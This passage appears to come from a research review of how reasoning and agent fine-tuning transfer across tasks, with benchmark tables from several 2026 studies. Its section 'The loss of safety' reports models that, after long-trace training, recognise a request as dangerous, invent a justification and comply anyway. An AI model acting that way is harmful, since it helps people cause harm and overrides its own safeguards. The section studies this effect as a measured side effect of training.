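Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier experiments often stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned several base models on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. They trained for eight passes through the data, or 640 steps. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base are averages of three runs.

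| Test | Base | Step 20 | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per GPQA answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

After one pass, the model gained 13 points in maths but only about 4 in science and programming, and it followed instructions less well than before. After eight passes, it had gained nearly 22 points in science and 17 in programming, and it followed instructions slightly better than the base model. In a separate one-pass run with a lower learning rate, maths improved by 4 points, science did not improve, and programming and instruction following got worse. A researcher who ran only that experiment would have concluded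 that SFT does not transfer.

Answer length helps explain the dip. At step 20 the average science answer was 23,300 tokens long and the limit was 32,768, so many answers must have been cut off. Ren and colleagues give an example from step 40 in which the model keeps recognising that it is stuck on a geometry problem but never finishes. The model had apparently learned to keep reasoning before it learned to reach a conclusion. If so, part of the recovery in science scores came from learning to stop, and the early fall doesn't mean that the model had forgotten any science. Learning to stop can't explain why the final scores were so far above those of the base model, which had no trouble stopping.

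Comparing Ren's experiment with Huan's suggests that answer format also affects scores. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random answers would be right about half the time. Huan's SFT model scored 2.3%, probably because it rarely answered in the expected form. Ren's model had the same base and teacher, and its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.0% after one pass. Huan's model may therefore have kept some of the general ability that SFT seemed to destroy.

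Extra training can reverse earlier gains. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes over the data, the LiveCodeBench score rose to 51.3% and then fell to 30.9%. Under moderate settings, though, too little training was the greater risk, and repeated passes over a small dataset worked better than one pass over a larger one.

The dip and recovery also appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and in other base model families, including IBM's Granite. Recovery was less complete for instruction following than for reasoning. Granite's programming score rose from 7.8% to 43.8%, but its instruction-following score (IFEval) fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and never regained its starting level.

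This pattern is the reverse of the one in the card game, where scores under the changed rule rose early and then fell. The two results are compatible. A model quickly learns the card game's short answers, and further training then reinforces a rule that is wrong for the test. Long traces take much longer to learn, and nothing in them conflicts with the science and programming tests.

### What the long traces add

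Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long traces for programming problems, which makes it possible to compare transfer in both directions.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% |
| Maths | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Programming | 95.7% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |

Training on programming traces improved MATH-500 scores as much as training on maths traces did. The difference on the 30 AIME problems could easily be chance. Programming traces had a clear 12-point advantage on LiveCodeBench. A different teacher wrote the programming traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject. Still, much of the gain seems to come from something the two datasets have in common.

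The researchers varied the maths data to find out what that is. One version kept the same problems and final solutions but removed the exploratory reasoning before them. A second version paired the same problems with solutions written by people, which were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. Another dataset replaced maths with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Its long traces include trying combinations, abandoning those that fail and checking the result, but no algebra, geometry or science.

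| Training data | Qwen3-14B: MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | InternLM2.5-20B: MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 53.7% | 17.6% | 20.9% |
| Maths, long traces | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 80.3% | 26.0% | 41.4% |
| Maths, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 57.9% | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Maths, human solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 45.7% | 3.9% | 29.3% |
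| Countdown, long traces | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 54.5% | 22.1% | 25.3% |

(The paper gives Qwen3-14B's base score on GPQA-Diamond as 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% elsewhere.)

Removing the exploratory reasoning cut Qwen's gain on MATH-500 from 17 points to 5, and its gain on LiveCodeBench from 18 to 3. Training on the shorter solutions led to better instruction following, with a score of 71.7% on IFEval compared with 68.9%. However, the long traces contain far more text, so training on them used many more tokens in the same number of steps.

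Training on human solutions lowered most of the reasoning scores and nearly halved Qwen's programming score. A study that used such data would have concluded that SFT fails to transfer, though the examples may be at fault. The ordinary baseline in *PLAN-TUNING* could have done poorly for the same reason, if its responses were similarly brief.

The most informative result comes from training on Countdown, which raised Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 score by almost 14 points, about four-fifths of the gain from maths traces. Familiarity with the answer format probably doesn't explain this gain, because maths solutions without long traces taught the same format and added only 5 points. The 9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is less certain because that test has 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

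Training InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model from another developer, on the same Countdown traces raised its MATH-500 score by less than a point. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model can reuse a procedure such as backtracking only if it already has enough knowledge of the new subject. Countdown traces can teach a model how to search for an answer, but searching won't help with a problem that requires a theorem the model hasn't learned.

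### Learned procedure or copied length?

The lengths of the answers support a further distinction between learning the procedure and copying its appearance.

| Model and training | MATH-500 before and after | Tokens per answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 77.8% → 91.5% | 1,100 → 2,300 |
| InternLM2.5-20B, Countdown | 53.7% → 54.5% | 1,300 → 7,900 |
| Qwen3-14B, maths | 77.8% → 95.1% | 1,100 → 5,300 |
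| InternLM2.5-20B, maths | 53.7% → 80.3% | 1,300 → 10,300 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 58.9% → 56.2% | 1,700 → 16,800 |

After Countdown training, InternLM wrote six times as much as before but was no more accurate in maths. The smallest Qwen model wrote ten times as much after maths training but did slightly worse. In one answer, it finds the right candidates early, then repeats "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it runs out of tokens. It had learned to imitate the wording of a check without carrying one out. The larger Qwen model checks each candidate once, confirms the result by another method and stops.

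Ren and colleagues also compared how well the largest and smallest Qwen models predicted the teacher's traces after training. The larger model's advantage was greatest on mathematical terms and on words such as "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach. From only 11 traces, they infer that the small model had learned the calculations better than it had learned when to reconsider.

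Together, these results are good evidence that some models copy the length of the traces with little benefit. They also cast doubt on the idea that longer answers are enough to raise accuracy. The evidence that strong models learn a transferable procedure is weaker.

The line between strong and weak models isn't clear. InternLM gained 27 points on MATH-500 from maths traces, and about 20 on science, so it could learn from long traces when they covered the right material. It also gained 13 points on MMLU-Pro from Countdown, compared with Qwen3-14B's 4. Learned backtracking probably doesn't explain that gain, because maths solutions without long traces raised InternLM's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points. InternLM may instead have learned to give a readable answer, particularly as its base score on the four-option GPQA-Diamond was below the 25% expected from guessing.

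Ren and colleagues used a crude measure of backtracking, counting phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". On GPQA-Diamond, these phrases were more common in wrong answers than in right ones at every checkpoint. A model may backtrack often because the problem is hard, or it may write "wait" without changing its approach.

Finally, Qwen3-14B may already have been able to backtrack, even though its base version seldom used backtracking phrases. Training on Countdown may have elicited a habit acquired in pre-training, which would also explain why a toy game was enough. Sampling many attempts at each problem from the base model would help test this, and training on deliberately corrupted traces would show how much the result depends on the traces following a sound procedure.

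### The loss of safety

The reasoning gains came with greater compliance with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before fine-tuning, 23.3% after training on maths without long traces, and 53.7% after training on the same maths with long traces. None of the training examples had been chosen for harmful content.

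In many of the harmful answers, the model identified the danger, then gave a justification, such as an educational purpose, and continued. An automatic search for such phrases flagged 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without long traces and 67.3% after training with them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle.

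If they are right, this is another case of a procedure transferring, though an unwelcome one. The phrase counts are weak evidence, since a longer response has more room for the phrases the program looks for. The comparison of training sets is stronger evidence because both sets contained the same problems and solutions, so the long traces must have contributed to the change, through either their content or their length.

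### Comparing SFT and RL on equal terms

Ren and colleagues ran their own comparison of SFT and RL, using the same base model, maths problems and number of updates (640) for each. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including GPQA-Diamond (63.3% against 51.2% for the better of two RL runs) and LiveCodeBench (55.1% against 44.0%). Results for instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

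They caution that this doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, because they did not match total computation and RL is sensitive to reward design. The RL runs do look weak, since the better one reached 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, whereas Huan's RL model reached 55.7% from the same base model. SFT also trained on a stronger teacher's solutions, while RL had only the model's own attempts. Even so, RL on maths raised the science score by about 7 to 9 points, depending on the base score used, so both methods produced transfer.

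Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked what SFT would need to generalise as well as RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT on one correct solution per problem gave a smaller gain. SFT worked better with solutions from the RL-trained model than with solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and the best dataset took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

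The amount of data also mattered. In RL, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, so it learns from far more solutions than in SFT with one example per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore ran SFT on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, which closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, closed the rest. At this larger size, SFT on a mixture with 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model did better than RL.

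The researchers think the larger dataset helped because it included rarer methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used the rare methods more often and with more success on the broad MMLU-Pro test.

They also analyse a simplified model mathematically. Each question has K correct methods, and each method has its own clue in the problem. Since RL rewards any correct answer, it ends up giving every method a probability of about 1/K. SFT copies the frequencies in its training data, where one method dominates. Each test problem contains the clue for only one method. RL solves nearly all of these problems. SFT does too if that method accounts for at least 1/log K of the training solutions, but it succeeds at most half the time if the method's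 share is 1/K or less. For 100 methods, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

The analysis gives a clear reason why variety could matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. But it assumes that the model already knows which answer goes with each clue, and that training only changes which clues it attends to. So it explains how training elicits knowledge the model already has, but not how a model would learn a new method.

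These results need caution for two reasons. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7% and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. The last score is far below chance, which suggests unreadable answers, and this test alone accounts for about 3 of the 10 points by which RL raised the average. The best mixture is also uncertain, because the researchers compared mixtures by their scores on the target tests, and some of those scores varied erratically. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, the score was 47.8% with 30% of the data from Qwen3-14B, 28.2% with 50% and 52.9% with 70%.

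### What each side can still maintain

Supporters of SFT can argue that imitation does not in itself prevent transfer. In Ren's experiment, ordinary SFT on maths raised science scores by nearly 22 points, and the gain was consistent across three runs. Several reported failures to transfer depended on fixed instructions, poor solutions or short training. But in the comparisons where SFT did better than RL, it had advantages that RL lacked, so supporters cannot claim that SFT is generally better.

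Supporters of RL can point out that much of the best SFT data came from models trained by RL. Such models produced Lin's reasoning traces and most of Hou's best mixture, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, was among Ren's teachers. SFT may be able to pass on a flexible way of reasoning without being able to discover one. RL also needs no stronger teacher, and in Huan's experiment it improved results on non-reasoning tasks, where SFT did the most damage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, still starts from RL's advantage and tries to reduce it by filtering the SFT data.

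On planning, neither RL nor SFT is clearly better. Hou and colleagues also used ACPBench, and their model's score rose from 23.3% to 50.1% with RL and to 58.0% with SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions. SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions gave 45.3%. As in Huan's experiment, the best SFT model scored higher than the RL model. Unreadable answers from the base model may account for part of the rise from 23.3%.

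## Do agents carry planning habits from one environment to another?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has a program carry it out, and receives the result before choosing again. Training in one environment often raises an agent's success rate there by 40 points or more, but it usually changes the success rate elsewhere by much less, and sometimes lowers it. Part of that gap comes from formatting rather than planning, because a model can choose the right action but write it in a form that the new environment rejects.

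### What changes when a model acts

In the PDDL delivery problem, the model was given every fact and wrote the whole plan at once. An agent doing the same job might write "go to station", read the reply "You are at the station. You see a parcel", and only then decide to load it. Another delivery environment could differ in its interface (the names and format of the actions), its observations (which might be one sentence or a whole web page), and the number of turns a task takes.

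Any of these differences can cause a model that plans well to fail. A program that accepts only "drive(station)" will reject "go to station". A model trained on one-line replies may miss the parcel in a page of text. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake, as longer routes did for the route-finding models.

### The same actions under new names

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the names of the actions, to isolate the effect of the interface. One version uses synonyms and another uses meaningless symbols, but the prompt still describes what each action does.

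AgentLM-14B, a model fine-tuned on recordings of successful agents, scored 61.2 in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. In two versions of WebShop with new names, it scored 4.4 and 3.1. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0 with the original names and 56.4 and 50.5 with the new ones. But these are different models, so the training may not explain the difference, and the score of GPT-5-mini, which also lacked this training, collapsed in one of the renamed versions.

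A fairer test compares the same model before and after training. Gu and colleagues did this with four models. These are the models' scores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

| Model | Original names, before → after | First renaming, before → after | Second renaming, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 → 30.5 | 7.0 → 10.5 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 → 46.0 | 25.0 → 31.5 | 27.0 → 13.0 |
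| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 → 55.0 | 49.0 → 44.0 | 45.0 → 36.0 |

Training helped every model under the original names. Under the new names, it lowered the score in six of the eight comparisons. But ALFWorld was one of the worse cases. In BabyAI, where the agent moves around a small grid, Qwen3-8B still gained 21 and 13 points under the new names, down from 33.

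Some of the trained agents kept using the old action names even though the prompt listed the new ones. This resembles writing "unstack the parcel" in a delivery problem, but here the agent may have chosen the right action and given it the wrong name. A low score in an unfamiliar environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot plan there.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) argue in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that varying tool names during training only widens the set of interfaces the model depends on. Their method replaces tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", shows the model each example under two interfaces, and penalises it for giving equivalent tools different probabilities. On kinds of interface change absent from training, the accuracy of an ordinary trained agent fell by nearly 25%, and the new method recovered 10.5%. Similar training could make transfer experiments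 easier to interpret, since fewer failures would come from the interface.

### The same task in another framework

Programming agents offer a larger version of the same test. They run inside a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and determines when it has finished. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran the same models in four frameworks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. Developers had trained the two fine-tuned models below on recordings from OpenHands.

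| Framework | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base) | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% | 14.0% | 20.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuned models vary more between frameworks than their base models do. They attribute much of this variation to planning conventions, such as how to divide up the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. The lowest score after fine-tuning, however, occurred because OpenCode could not read SWE-Lego's tool-call format, so most runs contained no usable action.

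The gains over the base models suggest better transfer than the spread does. SWE-Lego gained 24 points in OpenHands, 21 in Claude Code and 30 in mini-swe-agent, which has no planning phase and lets the model use only a command line. Nebius gained 25 points in OpenHands and between 6 and 19 in the other frameworks. Much of what these models learned carried over when the new framework could parse their output. Since the task stayed the same, knowledge about fixing software may explain more of this transfer than planning does.

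To test planning more directly, Thangarajah and colleagues collected 576 successful Claude Code runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, wrote a plan and then followed it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on these runs and tested it with and without asking it to write its own plan first.

| Framework | No plan: base | No plan: trained | Own plan: base | Own plan: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
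| Claude Code 2.1.73 (newer) | Not reported | 54.6% | Not reported | 57.2% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

The trained model's scores held up in the newer version of Claude Code, but there is no base-model result to compare them with, so the size of the gain is unknown. In the two other frameworks, the gains without a plan were 1.6 and 3.8 points, compared with 10.0 in the training framework. The paper reports larger gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points, but these compare the trained model with a plan to the base model without one. When both models wrote a plan, the gains were 2.0 and 5.2 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the 5.2-point gain is much evidence of transfer, and it comes from a single training run.

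Training on the planning phase alone raised the score in Claude Code by 11 points even when the model wrote no plan. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that the model had absorbed the framework's planning conventions. But the 576 planning phases supplied 14,162 training examples, or about 25 turns each, because the planner explored the code before it wrote anything. The model could have learned to use Claude Code's tools from those turns. Training on the execution phase alone, or on deliberately poor plans, would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave both experiments for future work.

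### Five environments

A new environment changes the task as well as the interface. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models by RL in each of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (a text game about making items in Minecraft).

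The first experiments varied only task difficulty. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% from training on hard tasks. In ALFWorld, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones from 21.4% to 89.7%. The gain in SearchQA was smaller, from 10.4% to 21.1%. An agent can therefore apply much of what it learns on easy tasks to hard ones when the actions and surroundings stay the same.

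Changing the environment gave a different result. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores.

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
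| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments.

BabyAI accounts for more than half of the larger model's total cross-domain gain, and without it as a target, the average gain falls to 1.7 points. Training in any of the other four environments raised the BabyAI score by between 6 and 13 points, although shopping and household chores have little in common with moving around a grid. Because the benefit depends so little on the source, it may come from general practice at acting in turns.

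Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, the largest cross-domain gain. In Xi and colleagues' example of how it helped, the base model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box and gets irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searches for the main details and then picks the right item from the results. This is a reusable habit, although the interface is partly shared because both environments have a search action.

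Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect and cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues think that the agent came to rely on this list and struggled without it. The drop is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, because adding BabyAI training to a model already trained on TextCraft also lowered its WebShop score, from 38.3 to 23.0. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same BabyAI training, which the explanation doesn't account for.

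The interface may also explain why training elsewhere helped so little in ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. An agent that uses the wrong wording gets no hint about how to correct it. In other failures, the agent seems instead to have lost track of the task. Agents trained in WebShop contradicted or forgot their earlier steps in 4.3% of their failed WebShop runs, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere, based on a language model's classification of the errors.

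Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in two environments in succession, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by only 2 points on average, although the largest loss was 9 points. In the second environment, the model scored lower than one trained there alone in 15 of the 20 cases, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20, although Xi and colleagues report that training in succession matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone. Earlier experience therefore gave little lasting advantage, though it could still have made learning faster.

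### Which environments do the least damage?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked what makes one training environment better than another when nobody knows where the agent will be used. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with tasks similar to ALFWorld's but harder. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert SciWorld runs mixed with some of its own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it with RL in a single environment per run, using three seeds for each environment.

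| RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All 12 cross-domain scores fell after training. Liu and colleagues highlight that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld, which is more realistic and more similar to SciWorld. The final scores were 13.0% and 10.0%, both lower than before training, so Sokoban training did less harm than ALFWorld training but did not help.

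Even this advantage may reflect how much the model had learned. After 150 steps, training on Sokoban had produced an in-domain gain of 36 points, compared with 61 for ALFWorld. After 300 steps, the Sokoban gain reached 68 points and the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, about the same as after ALFWorld training. Sokoban training kept its advantage on WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5% for ALFWorld.

The results look worse than those of Xi and colleagues partly because the starting model had already been trained in three of the four environments, so it had more skill to lose. The environments also differ despite their shared names. In Liu's version of ALFWorld, the prompt lists every valid action, whereas in Xi's it doesn't.

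Liu and colleagues propose that two properties of a training environment protect an agent's abilities in other environments. One is the richness of its observations, measured by their average length. Observations averaged about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and about 2,900 to 3,100 in Sokoban, SciWorld and WebShop. The other is planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. The average was 44.0 steps for Sokoban, 43.5 for SciWorld, 42.0 for ALFWorld and 33.9 for WebShop.

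The planning measure reflects failure more than long plans. If the starting model's success rates in the table also held for the attempts measured here, its successful attempts took only about 7 steps in Sokoban, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld. Sokoban's average is high because the model failed 86% of the time. With only four environments, many other differences could also produce the same ranking.

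Liu and colleagues experimentally tested only the richness of observations. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a note in ALFWorld that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Across three training environments and two starting models, the average score in the other environments improved in all six cases, by between 1 and 5 points, but in most cases it remained below the starting model's score. This is reasonable evidence that practice at ignoring distractions limits the drop in performance in other environments. However, it concerns how an agent reads its surroundings and doesn't test the role of planning.

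Removing the written reasoning had a larger effect. A model trained in ALFWorld without reasoning before each action still gained 51 points there, but it scored only 1.0% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% for the model trained with reasoning. This suggests that it could no longer use the shop. Habits that work in one environment can evidently be useless in another, and a model that reasons about each observation has more chance to detect that its environment has changed.

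The goals used in training may also affect transfer. In *State2State* (2026), RL on human-written tasks in ScienceWorld (SciWorld) transferred little to ALFWorld. Training the model for the same number of steps to reach situations found by exploration transferred better, perhaps because the model learned more about how objects behave in such worlds.

That kind of knowledge can transfer without any planning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an action. Training on computer-terminal sessions alone raised its prediction score for software projects from 52.0 to 63.5 and for search from 20.2 to 32.0. These gains appeared within ten training steps, which suggests the model already had much of this knowledge. An agent that improves in a new environment may therefore have become better at predicting the effects of its actions, while still choosing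 among them in much the same way.

### From office work to software

The most striking example of transfer between kinds of work comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that such data is broadly useful. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns.

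The model rarely completed enough of a task for RL to work with a pass-or-fail reward, so it first learned from 3,000 high-scoring runs by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. RL then rewarded it for the share of each task's requirements it met. Its success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, and from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 office tasks kept out of training.

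The software gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test problems. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the base model had failed. A net gain of 5.8 points on 731 tasks implies that it also failed about 35 that the base model had solved. The standard error of the paired difference is then about 1.4 points.

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain to four general habits: choosing a suitable immediate goal, keeping track of relevant information, remembering the wider requirements, and checking the result. In one software task, the base model replaced some functions and confirmed that the new ones were available, but left other code calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and updated them. Similarly, in a library task, the base model extracted 44 history books from a spreadsheet without checking that it had read the whole catalogue, while the trained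 model compared two views of the file and found 347 entries in each.

Some of these differences appear across the full software test.

| Behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Repeated material among information retrieved | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 416 | 112 |

Copied wording does not easily explain the increase in testing, because office tasks give a model little reason to run a software test. The model probably learned to check its work and applied that habit using commands it already knew. This would be a form of elicitation useful for planning. But the share of runs with a test rose by 36 percentage points while the success rate rose by only 6, so much of the extra testing did not lead to a solution.

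The explanation for the gain is much less certain than the gain. Ritchie and colleagues identified the four habits by comparing runs only on tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed. Selecting tasks this way will nearly always make the trained model appear to have better habits. The analysis leaves out the 35 or so tasks that only the base model passed, where the trained model might have checked too little or lost track of a requirement.

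The warm-up on Kimi's runs could also have taught the model to work more carefully in general. In that case, the gain came from imitating a stronger agent, and the long office tasks were incidental. The study reports no score for the model after the warm-up alone. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they did only one training run and made no comparison with an equal amount of software training. Persistence or better use of tools could also account for part of the gain.

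### From games to mathematics

Games test transfer between very different interfaces, because a move in a game is never the answer to a maths problem. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models that played against themselves, rewarding whichever side won. The models played three simple games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Although this training included no maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of maths and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

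Memorised openings are a poor explanation for this gain. They might help in noughts and crosses, but Kuhn poker ends after a few decisions, and training on it alone raised the average to 43.4%. Learning to beat one opponent doesn't explain the gain either. A model trained against a fixed version of Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, yet its reasoning improved less than that of the model that played against itself.

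Elicitation is a stronger alternative explanation. The gain shrank to 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 points for a model already trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. In a test on six games, three of them new, Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of the time before training and 59.5% afterwards. The ordinary instruction-trained version, with no training on these games, won 57.6%. General training therefore also provides much of what the games taught, perhaps including how to give a readable answer. The base model won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, but every game-trained version won more than 97%, even the one that had practised only noughts and crosses.

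Memorised openings are a bigger concern in chess, because records of them are plentiful. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess and on games between language models, then applied RL with rewards from the chess program Stockfish. The trained model played much better and also improved in programming, maths and logic. Memorised openings cannot explain the improvement outside chess, but distillation might, because the games included other models' reasoning. Testing a model trained only with RL on chess would show whether playing chess was enough to produce that improvement.

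## How much of a gain comes from the opening words?

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by changing how its responses begin while changing little of what follows. In the clearest example, a base model given two opening tokens matched an RL-trained version on competition maths. The main evidence comes from RL in maths and coding, but researchers could run the same tests on models fine-tuned on plans.

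### Splitting a gain in two

Call the problem x, the opening of the response c and the rest of it, the continuation, y. The probability of the whole response is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model starts with c. The second is the chance that it continues with y once it has started that way. Training can change either one, and accuracy depends on both:

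accuracy = Σ p(c | x) a(x, c)

Here a(x, c) is the chance that a response starting with c ends in a correct answer, and the sum covers every possible opening.

Suppose a model starts its answer to a delivery problem either by writing "The goal is" or by listing actions straight away. In this invented example, the base model states the goal first on 20% of problems and solves 70% of those. It solves 30% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%. After fine-tuning on block plans, it states the goal first on 90% of problems and solves 80% of those, but it still solves only 30% of the rest. Its accuracy is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%, a gain of 37 points.

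Taking the opening from one model and the continuation from the other gives two more scores.

| Opening from | Continuation from | Deliveries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 38% |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model | 66% |
| Base model | Fine-tuned model | 40% |
| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | 75% |

Changing only the opening adds 28 points, and changing only the continuation adds 2. The remaining 7 points appear only when both change, because the better continuation helps mainly after the better opening. Any single figure for the opening's share depends on how those 7 points are assigned, so it is safer to report all four scores.

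### Two tokens in place of training

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* applies this idea to Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. The researchers listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. This method needed no answer key. The chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". They then supplied it on every test problem and compared the results with those of a version of the model trained by RL on maths.

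| Test | Base model | Base model with the opening | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
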